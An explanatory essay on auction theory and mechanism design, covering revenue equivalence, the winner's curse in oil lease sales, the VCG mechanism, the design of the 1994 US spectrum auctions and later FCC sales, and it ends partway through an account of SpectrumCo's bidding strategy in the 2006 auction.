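# Auctions and market design: when formal theory gives real strategic leverage

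## What auction theory and mechanism design are

Auction theory is the branch of game theory that studies how people bid under given rules. Mechanism design starts instead from a desired result, such as an object going to whoever values it most, and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. Both subjects are mathematical, and economists worked out most of their core between about 1960 and the early 1980s. Governments have since used them to sell radio frequencies, and search engines use them to sell advertising space. A related subject, matching theory, helps assign young doctors to hospitals and kidneys to patients.

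A game, in the technical sense, consists of participants, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, which in an auction means a rule giving a bid for every value the bidder might place on the object. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing only their own. This definition does not guarantee that real people will reach an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), its background paper for the Nobel prize to Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, that equilibrium theory mainly describes players who have had a chance to learn from experience or to coordinate their expectations in some other way.

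A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or bid into an outcome and payments. The formal version, which Novikov (2026) sets out in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives each participant i some private information θᵢ, called a type. In the simplest mechanisms the designer just asks for the types and applies a function F to the answers. Such a mechanism is strategy-proof if

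uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

for every true type θᵢ, every false report θᵢ′ and every combination θ₋ᵢ of what the others report, where uᵢ is the participant's payoff. In words, reporting truthfully is a best choice whatever others do.

### The four standard auctions

In an English auction the price rises until only one bidder is left. In a Dutch auction it starts high and falls until somebody accepts it; the Aalsmeer flower market in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day this way. The other two formats use sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins in both. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, traces second-price auctions back to nineteenth-century stamp collecting.

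The economist William Vickrey compared the four formats in 1961. He assumed private values, meaning that an item's worth differs by bidder and each bidder knows what it is worth to them. Under that assumption the four formats reduce to two. A bidder in a Dutch auction chooses only the price at which to stop the clock and learns nothing useful before then, so the problem is the same as choosing a first-price bid. In an English auction, a sensible bidder stays in until the price passes their own value. The winner then pays the price at which the last rival dropped out, which is roughly what they would pay in a second-price auction.

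In a second-price auction, no bid does better than bidding truthfully. Suppose the object is worth v to a bidder, and let h be the highest bid anyone else makes. If h is below v, a bid of v wins and gains v − h. Any other bid above h wins at the same price, and any bid below h loses and gains nothing. If h is above v, a bid of v loses and gains nothing, while a bid high enough to win would mean paying more than the object is worth. (If h equals v, winning and losing are both worth nothing.) The bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, and they can choose it without guessing what their rivals will do. Even so, people in laboratory experiments find their best strategy more easily in an English auction than in a second-price one, though the two require the same reasoning under private values.

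A first-price auction has no such shortcut. A lower bid means a better price but a smaller chance of winning, and how the two trade off depends on what the rivals do. Take two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that one of them always bids half of their value. That bidder's bids lie evenly between 0 and ½, so the other bidder, bidding b, wins with probability 2b and can expect a gain of

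(v − b) × 2b = 2vb − 2b².

This is largest where 2v − 4b = 0, which means b = v/2. Bidding half your value is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both bidders to do so. With N bidders, the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N times the value, or nine tenths of the value when there are ten bidders.

The seller's average revenue is 1/3 in both formats. A first-price auction brings in half of the higher value, which averages 2/3, and a second-price auction brings in the lower value, which averages 1/3. In any single sale, revenue can differ widely between the formats. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the seller gets 0.45 from a first-price auction and 0.8 from a second-price one. With values of 0.9 and 0.2, the seller gets 0.45 and 0.2. Second-price revenue has four times the variance, but a seller who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either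 format.

This is a case of the revenue-equivalence theorem. Vickrey proved it for particular distributions. In 1981 Roger Myerson, who also worked out when a reserve price (the lowest price at which the seller will sell) raises revenue, extended it to every auction that gives the object to the bidder with the highest value and in which a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to pay nothing. All such auctions bring in the same revenue on average. The theorem assumes that:

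- values are private and statistically independent;
- all bidders draw their values from the same distribution;
- bidders are risk-neutral, so that only their average gain matters to them;
- everyone plays the equilibrium, which among other things rules out collusion.

Real sales often break these conditions. If one bidder tends to have higher values than another, a first-price auction can give the object to the bidder who values it less, and either it or a second-price auction may earn more, depending on the distributions of values. Risk-averse bidders with private values bid higher in a first-price auction than risk-neutral ones would, to improve their chances of winning. If bidders' estimates are related, open bidding lets them learn from one another. In 1982 Milgrom and Robert Weber proved that the English auction then earns at least as much as the second-price auction, which earns at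 least as much as the first-price auction. They still assumed that bidders are risk-neutral and similar to one another.

The empirical evidence is also mixed. An early comparison of US Forest Service timber sales found higher revenue from sealed bids, but later work found no significant difference, and revenue equivalence failed in laboratory tests with private values. The theorem is more useful as a checklist of assumptions than as a forecast, since a seller who believes that the format matters must also believe that one of the assumptions is false, and should be able to say which.

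### Common values and the oil leases

Private values suit a painting that somebody wants to hang on the wall, but they suit an oil lease badly, because the oil under a tract is worth much the same to any company and nobody knows before drilling how much there is. Such a shared but uncertain value is called a common value. Many sales mix the two kinds, as Kagel (2003) points out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*. For example, the buyer of the painting may also plan to resell it.

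Suppose a tract is worth 100, and each company's geologists produce an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one averages about 117 with two companies and about 141 with ten. If every company bids three-quarters of its estimate, the winner makes money on average when there are two bidders but loses money when there are ten. The winner's curse is the tendency for the bidder who most overestimated the item to win a common-value auction.

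A bidder can avoid the winner's curse by working out, before bidding, what the item would be worth if their own estimate turned out to be the highest, and bidding on that basis. Under private values, more competition is a reason to bid closer to one's value. Under common values that pressure remains, but each new rival also makes the winning estimate more likely to be too high. Wilson derived the equilibrium for this kind of auction in a 1969 paper.

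Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell studied the problem from the bidder's side. They worked for the oil company Atlantic Refining, later Atlantic Richfield or Arco, and described the effect in a 1971 paper. Capen told the story to AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. In the early 1960s Atlantic won almost everything it bid on at a sale of leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and was short of money for a couple of years afterwards. Management asked the research department for help. Campbell started from Lawrence Friedman's doctoral thesis on bidding, which contained an error but pointed towards bidding below one's estimate. At the next sale Campbell cut the bids by about 30 percent. But the geologists had already lowered their estimates of the odds of finding oil, and the geophysicists had lowered theirs of the size of the targets, each without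 knowing about the others, and Atlantic bought nothing.

Campbell and Clapp then corrected the error and built a simulation that played out the bidding 20,000 times. Based on past sales, the team modeled bids with a lognormal distribution, which is lopsided, with a long tail of very high values. The simulation led them to recommend bidding about 30 percent of the estimated value, adjusted for competition and uncertainty. Atlantic generated its bids this way for more than thirty years, starting in 1967. Capen, an engineer, recalled long afterwards that the method saved the company about $300 million in one sale. His recollection doesn't include what Atlantic would otherwise have bid, so the figure deserves only limited weight.

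Studies disagree on whether the rest of the industry was overpaying. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) reports figures from the 1971 paper on the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On 77 percent of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. These gaps show how widely estimates differed, but not that anyone bid irrationally. Walter Mead and two colleagues later studied the returns on Gulf leases sold from 1954 to 1969 and calculated an average loss of $192,128 on each of 1,223 leases, 62 percent of which were dry. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau studied nearly the same leases, using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and found an average profit of $1.63 million in 1972 dollars.

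The second group also ran a more telling test, which Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) describe in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*. They multiplied all of a company's bids by a constant, left everyone else's bids unchanged and recalculated the company's profit. For 12 of the 18 companies and groups, the best constant was below one, so they would have earned more by bidding less. Texaco would have done best at 15 percent of its actual bids and the consortium that included Arco at 45 percent, though most of these sales took place before Arco adopted its new method. These results are calculated in hindsight, and luck on one or two tracts could change the best constant for some firms.

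Hendricks and colleagues also found that, on tracts in unexplored areas, winners lost money on average when there were seven or more bidders. *Bidding and production relationships for federal OCS leases* (US Geological Survey, 1973) had reported a similar pattern, in which the leases with the most and highest bids tended to produce more revenue, but less revenue per dollar paid at the sale. The winner's curse would explain these results, but they could also arise if companies bid sensibly for the number of rivals they expected and sometimes faced more rivals than that.

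Many economists doubted the engineers because they expected experienced companies not to repeat an expensive mistake for years. Kagel mentions a more cynical reading, that loud warnings about overbidding are a way to get competitors to bid less. Capen's recollections give this some support. He recalled that Arco's lawyers were reluctant to release the paper, while the research staff saw the advantage of telling everyone, and that the head of research called the plan "legalized collusion". A self-serving warning can still be correct, and *On Competitive Bidding* (1975), an article in the journal *Operations Research*, contains a formal model that supports the engineers' hypothesis and extends it well beyond oil.

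Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of inferring motives from field data because the experimenter knows what the object is worth. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each jar worth $8, to business students. The average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Kagel and colleagues let people bid repeatedly and see the results. Beginners lost an average of $2.57 per auction where equilibrium play would have earned them $1.90, and about 40 percent of them went bankrupt. People with some experience made money against two or three rivals but lost money against five or six, because they bid higher in the larger group. Managers from construction firms, who bid for a living, did no better than students. The experimenters' explanation was that the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but not the theory behind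 them, so they had nothing to apply in an unfamiliar setting.

The oil data also show how little theory could do for a company without the facts. Some leases lay next to tracts where a company had already struck oil, and the firms that owned those tracts knew far more than outsiders about what was underground. Neighbours that won these leases kept 42 percent of the tract's value after drilling costs, while outsiders that won kept 6 percent and made an average profit of about zero. Theorists predict this result when one bidder is better informed than the rest, but an outsider who knew the prediction could only have learned from it to be careful. In AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, John Morgan, an economist at Berkeley, said that how far to cut a bid depends on how many rivals there are and what strategies they use, and that oil companies are lucky to have a long record of past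 sales to study.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

Economists developed the general form of Vickrey's single-object rule between 1961 and 1973 and named it the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, after Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Every participant reports what each possible outcome would be worth to them, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays the amount by which their presence reduces the total value for everyone else.

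Suppose two neighbouring plots of land are for sale. A developer would pay 10 for the pair and has no use for one alone. Ann wants the east plot, which is worth 7 to her, and Ben wants the west plot, which is worth 6 to him. Selling to Ann and Ben gives a total value of 13, more than the developer's 10, so they win. Without Ann, the developer would win and get a value of 10. With her there, the other bidders get only Ben's 6, so she pays the difference, 4. By the same calculation, Ben pays 10 − 7 = 3. Neither can do better by misreporting, because their own report affects what they pay only by changing who wins. With a single object, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the second-price auction is the single-object case of VCG.

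The seller has collected 7 for land that the developer would have bought for up to 10, and revenue can be lower still. If the plots are worth 10 each to Ann and Ben, neither one's presence makes the others worse off, so both pay zero. Now suppose the plots are worth only 2 to each. Ann and Ben ought to lose, but if they agree to report 10 apiece, they win both plots for nothing. One buyer posing as two people could do the same. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2004) tried to explain why a mechanism so popular with academics is so little used in practice. They list these faults: low or zero revenue, revenue that can fall as bids rise, collusion among losers, and false identities. The faults appear here because the developer wants both plots or neither. Truthful reporting is a desirable property, but a government would have trouble justifying to the public the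 sale of two licences for nothing.

### Strategic leverage

Strategic leverage is how much more a party gains by acting on strategic knowledge than it would have gained without that knowledge. It matters which party gains, and the comparison is usually the hard part, as with Capen's $300 million.

Whoever sets an auction's rules can use the theory to raise more money. Milgrom and Weber show that, under their assumptions, a seller can expect higher revenue if it publishes what it knows about the object, because better-informed bidders have less to fear from the winner's curse. The rule-setter may instead care more about efficiency, meaning that the items go to the bidders who value them most. Myers (2023) puts efficiency ahead of revenue in *Spectrum Auctions*, a book that draws on long experience at the UK communications regulator.

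A single bidder can gain too, as Arco did, but often only at someone else's expense. Every dollar Arco saved on a lease it would have won anyway was a dollar less for the US government. Participants as a whole, including the seller, gain only when the outcome improves, such as when an object goes to someone who can make better use of it. Reports of record auction revenue or of a bidder's savings are not evidence of such an improvement.

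Nobody developed this theory with such gains in mind. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission funded some of Wilson's work, and according to the Golden Goose Award's *Auction Design* (2014) it wanted progress in game theory and cared little about auctions. Milgrom wrote in SIEPR's *How obscure science led to spectrum auctions that connected the world* that none of the economists who later designed the US spectrum auctions had imagined such a sale when they began. The mathematics was in print for years before it had much financial effect. What turned abstract results into gains on that scale? Could an AI system deliberately restricted to the mathematics, with no models of people or of itself, achieve those gains, or would it lack the past bids, the engineering limits, the legal rules and the people who knew how to put them together?

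## The 1994 US spectrum auctions: designing the rules

Two early sales of broadcasting licences became standard warnings about careless auction design. In the early 1990s New Zealand sold licences by second-price auction with no reserve price. A University of Otago student bid $5 for a small-town television licence and paid nothing because nobody else bid. In 1993 Australia sold satellite television licences by first-price sealed bids without asking for deposits. An unknown bidder beat Rupert Murdoch and other large contenders, then defaulted and paid no penalty. The series of resales that followed delayed pay television by nearly a year. Alexandrova and Northcott's *Progress in Economics* describes both sales and contrasts them with the American auctions that began in 1994.

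New Zealand had chosen a second-price auction, a format that theorists admire, but when there was only one bidder, there was no second-highest bid to pay. In Australia, winning bidders failed to pay, a problem further from the textbook models, which assume that winners pay.

Before the auctions, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses private use of the airwaves, held hearings at which applicants argued that they deserved a licence. In 1982 Congress replaced the hearings with lotteries, which drew nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. A dentist or a flight attendant could enter, win and sell the licence to a phone company. In August 1993 Congress authorised auctions and gave the FCC one year to start the first. The agency met the deadline with about a week to spare (McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, *The Greatest Auction in History*).

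Nobody at the FCC knew how to run an auction. The agency gave the job to Evan Kwerel, a staff economist, who read what he could and wrote a proposal full of ideas and academic footnotes. Milgrom recalled in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024), a public conversation with Kwerel, that the phone companies could not tell whether the ideas were good or bad for them, so they called the professors in the footnotes. The FCC hired John McMillan, and bidders hired Milgrom, Wilson, Preston McAfee and at least four others.

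### Three choices

The FCC adopted the simultaneous ascending auction. All the licences are on sale at once, and companies bid on individual licences over a series of rounds. After each round everyone sees the bids, and any new bid must beat the standing high bid by a set amount. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round brings no new bids on any of them. For the main sales of mobile phone licences, the FCC divided the country into 51 large trading areas and those into 492 smaller ones.

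Theory leaned towards open bidding rather than sealed bids, mainly because Milgrom and Weber had shown that sellers tend to earn more when bidders can learn from one another. Differences between bidders strengthened the case. In a sealed auction, a strong company faces only weaker rivals and bids well below its value, while a weak company has to beat the strong one and bids closer to its own. The weak company therefore sometimes wins a licence that is worth more to the strong one, which would have raised its bid in an open auction.

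But theorists also had a good argument for sealed bids. In an open auction, members of a cartel can immediately see when one of them cheats and punish that bidder, whereas secret bids make cheating safe. Nobody could calculate which effect would be larger in this market. Alexandrova and Northcott point out that McMillan attributed the decision to judgement without explaining the basis for it. McAfee and colleagues later gave at least part of the reason, which was that they did not expect an organised conspiracy. This was a guess about the telephone industry that they could not have derived from any theorem.

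The second choice was whether to sell the licences at the same time or one after another. Suppose a bidder values two licences at $1 each but at $3 as a pair. It will pay up to $2 for the first if it expects to get the second for $1. Once it owns the first, the second adds $2 in value, so it will pay up to $2 for that too, and can end up paying $4 for a pair worth $3. This is the exposure problem, the risk of winning only some of a set of items worth much more together, or of overpaying to complete the set. In a sequential sale, the bidder has to forecast later prices. In a simultaneous sale, it can watch all the prices as they rise, though it may still win only one of the two licences.

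Even so, most of the economists involved favoured a sequential sale at first. Their side split because they could not agree on the order of sale. Companies proposed going from the largest area to the smallest, smallest to largest, east to west and west to east, and each order helped some firms and hurt others. Selling dozens of licences a day would also have required billion-dollar decisions within hours. Senior managers need days or weeks to change a decision of that size, so they could hardly have used the information an open auction is meant to produce.

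The objections to a simultaneous sale were practical: bidders might lose track of thousands of prices, a clerical error might lead to a lawsuit, and the auction might never end. Milgrom wanted to show that the design could work, but his client refused to pay for the programming. He hired a research assistant with his own money, had the auction coded in Excel and gave Kwerel the spreadsheets on a floppy disk. One spreadsheet let bidders enter bids and rejected any that broke the rules. Theory contributed more to this choice than to the other two, but it still took a working demonstration to answer the people who thought the design too complicated.

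The third choice was whether to allow package bids, in which a company makes a single all-or-nothing bid for several licences. Package bids would have removed the exposure problem, but they create another, which economists call the threshold problem. Suppose a developer would pay 10 for two plots of land, while Ann values one at 7 and Ben values the other at 6. If the developer bids 10 for the pair, Ann and Ben must together bid slightly more than 10 to win, and each would like the other to put up the larger share. If both hold out, the developer wins, even though the plots are worth a total of 13 to Ann and Ben.

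Which problem does more harm depends on how much more licences are worth together than apart, and nobody knew that. The FCC rejected package bids, which many academic economists supported, because it feared the threshold problem and the complexity.

None of the available models covered the auction as a whole. Almost all dealt with the sale of a single object to perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets. Alexandrova and Northcott stress that the designers could not just relax these assumptions and solve the models again, because nobody knew how.

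### The rules and the problems behind them

The full rules ran to more than 130 pages, and many of them were there to prevent bad behaviour that earlier design choices had made possible. When an auction ends only after everyone stops bidding, each bidder has a reason to wait, see what the others will pay and then pick the bargains, but if they all wait, nobody bids. Milgrom and Wilson addressed this with the activity rule, which requires each company to hold the high bid or make a new one on a certain share of the licences it hopes to win. Under a 50 percent rule, a company that wants to be able to buy 12 licences has to be active on at least six. If it is active on fewer, it can no longer bid on all 12 later.

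The share of its eligibility that a bidder must use has to rise as the auction goes on. In the early auctions it rose from 33 percent to 67 percent and then to 100 percent. With a one-third rule, prices can stall while bidders still want about three times as many licences as there are, because each has to bid on only a third of what it wants. But a low share leaves companies with unused eligibility, which makes it easy to switch to other licences when the ones they are bidding on become too expensive. Switching is harder at 100 percent. A company that wants any six neighbouring licences and loses its lead on three of them may be unable to move its bids on the other three without a penalty. After the first auction the FCC stopped counting licences and measured activity by the amount of spectrum multiplied by the population covered, so that New York would count for more than a small town.

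Each bidder also had five waivers, each good for sitting out one round without losing eligibility. The waivers gave some protection to a company whose computer failed or whose managers needed more time.

Each new bid had to exceed the standing bid by 5 to 20 percent. Halving this step roughly doubles the length of an auction, but a large step can give a licence to the wrong company, because the one that values it most may not be willing to pay a full step more. Milgrom argued that the expected loss is small. The mistake can happen only when the two highest values are within one step of each other. The probability of that is roughly proportional to the step, and the loss is at most one step, so the expected loss grows with the square of the step and is on the order of 1 percent for a 10 percent step. He convinced most of the economists, but the companies and the FCC stayed wary of large steps,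 so the FCC made the steps larger when bidding was busy and smaller when it slowed.

Allowing withdrawals partly solved the exposure problem. A company that was winning only part of the set of licences it wanted could withdraw a high bid, but if the licence then sold for less, it had to pay the difference. A company that withdrew a $10 million bid on a licence that later sold for $8 million would owe $2 million. The penalty had to be large enough to keep bids meaningful, but not so large that companies would be afraid to try for a set at all.

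The FCC addressed Australia's problem by requiring bidders to deposit an upfront payment before the auction. It deducted any penalties from the deposit and refunded losing bidders.

Congress wanted licences to reach small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minorities. The traditional method was to reserve some licences for these groups. McAfee and McMillan preferred bidding credits, which give a favoured company a discount on its bid. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a large company and 80 to a small one. With no credit, the large company wins at about 80. With a 10 percent credit, the small company can bid up to 89, because it would pay only 90 percent of that, and the large company has to pay about 89 to win. A modest credit can therefore raise revenue. With a 25 percent credit, the small company can bid up to 107, so it wins at about 100 and pays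 75. The government then receives less than it would with no credit, and the licence goes to the company that values it less.

In its first auction, which sold paging licences, the FCC offered favoured companies a 25 percent credit, and none of them won anything. It raised the credit to 40 percent in the second paging auction, and favoured companies won every licence that carried it. Even after the discount, they paid only slightly less than others paid for similar licences. McAfee and colleagues took this as a sign that some of them were nearly as strong as ordinary bidders, and had perhaps been set up to collect the credit.

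The last rule capped each company's spectrum at 45 megahertz in any one area. Each area already had two cellular operators, and the FCC set the cap low enough that neither could buy one of the large new licences there. That guaranteed at least three new competitors in every area. The cap was crude but much easier to enforce than antitrust law.

### Plott's laboratory

Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, worked on the auctions from the autumn of 1993 to the autumn of 1994. He ran small auctions with students, told each student what a licence was worth to them, and paid attention to details that a theorist would leave out. In one series, the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out until one was left. Some stayed in after the price had passed their own value to make a rival pay more, and risked winning a licence they did not want at that price. The resulting price bubbles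 were larger when bidders could see that rivals were still in. Plott knew of no theoretical basis for this. When he removed the information, the bubbles shrank or disappeared, but bidders in a shared room could still pick it up from something as small as the click of a key.

The experiments also showed that a rule's effect generally depended on the other rules and on the software. Theorists usually couldn't predict the combined effect, so Plott's team tested complete packages of rules and software, and tested them again after every significant change.

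The testing had three stages. Students first took part in mock auctions on the FCC's own software. The team then paid the same students to try to wreck the auction, for instance by withdrawing a bid and then bidding again, and to keep diaries of what they tried. Finally, a separate program repeated all the FCC program's calculations on data from the mock auctions to catch errors. Plott later sat on a committee that advised the FCC during the first real auction, in July 1994. He could tell the committee that changing the time between rounds would do little harm, because his team had already tried it.

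Plott's team could check whether the right bidder had won a laboratory auction, but in a real one nobody outside the companies knows what the licences are worth to them. So the researchers ran laboratory auctions that matched the real one as closely as they could and compared how prices moved. The paths were very similar, and since the laboratory auctions had reached efficient prices, the researchers argued that the real one probably had too. The argument is clever but indirect, since they had to guess the companies' values to build the laboratory version, and two auctions can follow similar price paths without being equally efficient.

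Scholars disagreed about how much credit theory deserved. In a 1996 article, McAfee and McMillan wrote that the FCC had chosen a new format over previously tried ones because theorists predicted better results. Plott saw the models as useful starting points. *Building economic machines* (Guala 2001) gives both modelling and experiment major roles in the history. Alexandrova and Northcott side mostly with Plott, though they accept that the design would have been impossible without modern auction theory. McAfee and colleagues later came close to this position, calling theory "a guide, not a destination" and writing that the economists' job was never to prove that some mechanism was optimal.

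That seems right for the rules as a whole. Theory supplied the dangers to guard against and several of the remedies, and before July 1994 the only evidence that the remedies worked together came from the experiments.

### What the auctions achieved

The FCC held seven auctions between 1994 and 1996, allocating several thousand licences and raising about $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. Similar licences sold for similar prices, many companies acquired the regional sets of licences they wanted, and few licences changed hands in the next few years. The clearest example is the second paging auction, which offered 30 licences, six frequency bands in each of five regions. Bidders combined the regional licences in four of the six bands into national networks. One price differed from those of similar licences, after a bidder had tried to manipulate the auction,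 failed and withdrawn.

These are good signs, but none of them measures the gain from the design, because nobody knows what a sealed-bid sale of the same licences would have raised. Similar prices are probably the best evidence, because a sequential sale can easily produce different prices for identical items. The lack of resale is weaker evidence, because there might be little resale even after a poor allocation. McAfee and colleagues argue in the same paper that resale is slow and expensive, and that cellular licences remained a patchwork twelve years after they were first allocated.

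### Who paid the theorists

Edward Nik-Khah, a historian of economics, compared the published accounts with unpublished papers in the FCC's archives and reached a much harsher verdict. He argues that a handful of large telecommunications companies got a design that served their own strategies, and that their aims took priority over both the scientific aims of mechanism design and the government's policy goals.

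Most of the theorists worked for companies that were about to bid, and they advised them on bidding strategy once the auction began. Some of the arguments over the rules clearly reflected commercial interests. MCI, the only major telephone company with no spectrum, pressed for a single national licence. Companies that already held regional licences mostly wanted to fill the gaps around them, so the sale of many separate licences suited them.

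McAfee and colleagues reply that academic economists were generally unwilling to defend a client's goals against the public interest, and that their presence kept the debate on the public interest. They also credit Reed Hundt, the FCC's chairman, with resisting industry pressure. These are the designers' own accounts, so they are weak evidence. The spectrum cap is stronger evidence for their side, since it kept existing operators from buying the large licences in their own areas. Nik-Khah makes a strong case about motive, but it is harder to show that neutral designers would have chosen differently, because theory left so many of the choices open.

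The policy charge has better support, and the strongest evidence is the C block, a group of mobile phone licences that the FCC reserved for smaller companies. Winners could pay over ten years, with 10 percent down. Bids reached about $10 billion by May 1996, roughly half of the $20 billion total, and prices per head of population were more than twice those in the sale to large companies a year earlier. Many winners then could not pay, and spectrum meant for new competitors went unused for years. The largest winner, NextWave, had bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licences and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences and tried to sell them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law did not allow the cancellation.

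Arguably, the bidding rules worked and the credit terms failed. A company that has put down 10 percent holds something close to an option. It can keep the licence if prices rise and walk away from most of the debt if they fall. Such terms favour the most optimistic bidders and those with the least of their own money at stake. Still, the C block repeated Australia's mistake three years later and at greater cost, even though the FCC had access to some of the world's best auction theorists. The FCC stopped offering instalments in 1997.

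### How the FCC sells spectrum now

The FCC still uses the 1994 format for smaller sales. In February 2027 it will use it to sell 132 permits for FM radio stations, with bidders' identities hidden until the end, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Sets Procedures, Dates, and Minimum Bids for Full Power FM Auction*. For mobile spectrum, the agency has switched to clock auctions, in which the auctioneer announces prices and bidders state the quantities they want. The price rises wherever demand exceeds supply.

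The most recent large sale opened on June 2, 2026, and offered 200 licences in the AWS-3 frequencies. It was the first auction since the FCC's legal authority to hold them lapsed in 2023. The FCC used a variant of the clock auction called clock-1, in which each item is one specific licence, so a bidder answers only yes or no to each price. Bidding closed on June 23 after 72 rounds. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) reports a total of $3.57 billion from seven winners. Verizon bid $3.16 billion, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*, and Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T together accounted for all but about $12 million of the total. Discounts for small and rural companies came to $541,250. Most of the proceeds will repay a Treasury loan that funds the removal of Chinese equipment from American networks.

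The licences were left over from a sale that began in 2014, in which some winners defaulted and other bidders withdrew. The old withdrawal rule still applied. Because the penalty depends on the eventual price, for licences that had gone unsold the FCC could not calculate the final amounts until this auction closed, more than eleven years later. Payment terms are now strict. Winners owed 20 percent by July 13 and the rest by July 27. A company that defaults must cover any shortfall when the licence is resold, plus 20 percent of its own bid or the new one, whichever is lower.

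A much larger sale, of frequencies in the upper C-band, will start on April 27, 2027. The FCC proposed the format in a public notice in July and, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*, adopted final procedures in November. The sale covers 3,248 licences, with eight equal blocks in each of 406 areas. Under the July proposal, companies would first bid in a clock auction for a number of blocks in each area, without choosing specific ones. All winners in an area would pay the same price per block, so the rules would automatically produce the equal prices that counted as evidence of success in the 1990s. In a second phase, winners could pay extra for particular frequencies, and each winner would receive adjacent blocks.

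The proposal keeps the simultaneous ending and the activity rule, but the required activity level starts at 95 percent instead of rising from 33 percent. A company cannot give up a block unless another company wants it. Small firms get credits of 15 or 25 percent, which the FCC proposed to cap at $25 million per company. The spectrum cap is gone. The FCC declined to set a limit before the auction and will review the winners' holdings case by case afterwards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026).

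Bidders will also have to allow for the cost of moving the satellite operators that now use these frequencies. The winners will pay this cost, which no auction model includes. *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the operators have put it at $4.33 billion.

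## SpectrumCo in 2006: a bidder who used the theory

In August 2006 the FCC opened Auction 66, a sale of frequencies for mobile phones and wireless broadband. It offered 1,122 licences to 168 bidders under the simultaneous ascending format, which the FCC had changed only in detail since 1994. Bidding closed on September 18 after 161 rounds and raised nearly $13.9 billion (FCC 2006). The third-largest winner was SpectrumCo, a consortium led by cable television companies that wanted national coverage. It paid about a third less for its spectrum than the established phone companies did.

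SpectrumCo had hired the economists Jeremy Bulow, Jonathan Levin and Paul Milgrom as bidding advisers. Milgrom had helped to design the auction format twelve years earlier. The three disclose their advisory role and explain the strategy in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions* (2009). Most of what outsiders know about the bidding plan therefore comes from people with a reason to think well of it, and advisers are more likely to write up a success than a failure.

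### The entrant's problem

The FCC had divided the 90 megahertz on sale into six bands. Three bands, totalling 40 megahertz, consisted of large regional licences, with six regions covering the mainland. The other 50 megahertz was divided into much smaller licences, with two bands split into 176 areas each and one into 734. An established phone company could use almost any of these licences to strengthen its network. SpectrumCo needed all the major cities, but the FCC had again decided against package bids.

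That left SpectrumCo with a severe exposure problem. It could commit billions of dollars to some regions and then find that the rest cost too much. Reselling the unwanted licences would probably mean a loss, because the runner-up might have spent its money elsewhere by then and would know that nobody else had offered more.

Bulow and colleagues analyse the problem using an example with two licences, A and B. The pair is worth 10 to the bidder, and either licence alone is worth nothing. The price needed to win A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and the price needed to win B anywhere between 0 and 6, independently of A. If the bidder buys both whatever the prices, it pays 5 + 3 = 8 on average and makes an average profit of 2. It can do better by giving up when the pair looks likely to cost more than 10, and how much better depends on which price it discovers first.

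Suppose B sells first. Once the bidder owns B, it will always buy A, which then adds 10 in value and never costs more than 10. The average gain from buying A is 5, so the bidder should be willing to pay up to 5 for B. The price of B is below 5 with probability 5/6, and the average gain is then 2.5, so the expected profit is 5/6 × 2.5 = 2.083.

If A sells first, the bidder can expect to gain 10 − 3 = 7 from buying B afterwards, so it should bid up to 7 for A. Its expected profit is 7/10 × 3.5 = 2.45.

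In a simultaneous auction the bidder can do better still if it can steer the prices so that A reaches 6 just as B reaches 2. If both rivals are still bidding at that point, A will cost between 6 and 10, or 8 on average, and B between 2 and 6, or 4 on average. If the bidder won A at 6, it would expect to pay another 4 for B, and if it won B at 2, it would expect to pay another 8 for A. Either way the pair would cost 10 on average, leaving no expected profit, so the bidder quits. If one rival drops out earlier, the bidder takes that licence and then buys the other at any price. Compared with always buying both, this plan avoids the cases where A costs more than 6 and B more than 2. These have a probability of 4/10 × 2/3 = 4/15, and in them the pair would cost 12 on average, a loss of 2. The expected profit is therefore 2 + 4/15 × 2 = 2.533.

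The licences' values and the rivals' willingness to pay are the same in every version, so the bidder gains only by learning more before it has to commit. It therefore wants the more uncertain price to rise first. For SpectrumCo, the uncertain prices were those of the coastal licences.

Bidders can influence the pace in several ways. They can hold back from some licences in the early rounds, when the activity rule is looser. They can "park", which means bidding on licences they do not want to keep, so as to preserve their eligibility for later. They can also make a jump bid, well above the required minimum. The FCC's (2006) rules for the sale gave bidders a choice of nine amounts for each licence in each round, and the highest was 1.8 times the minimum.

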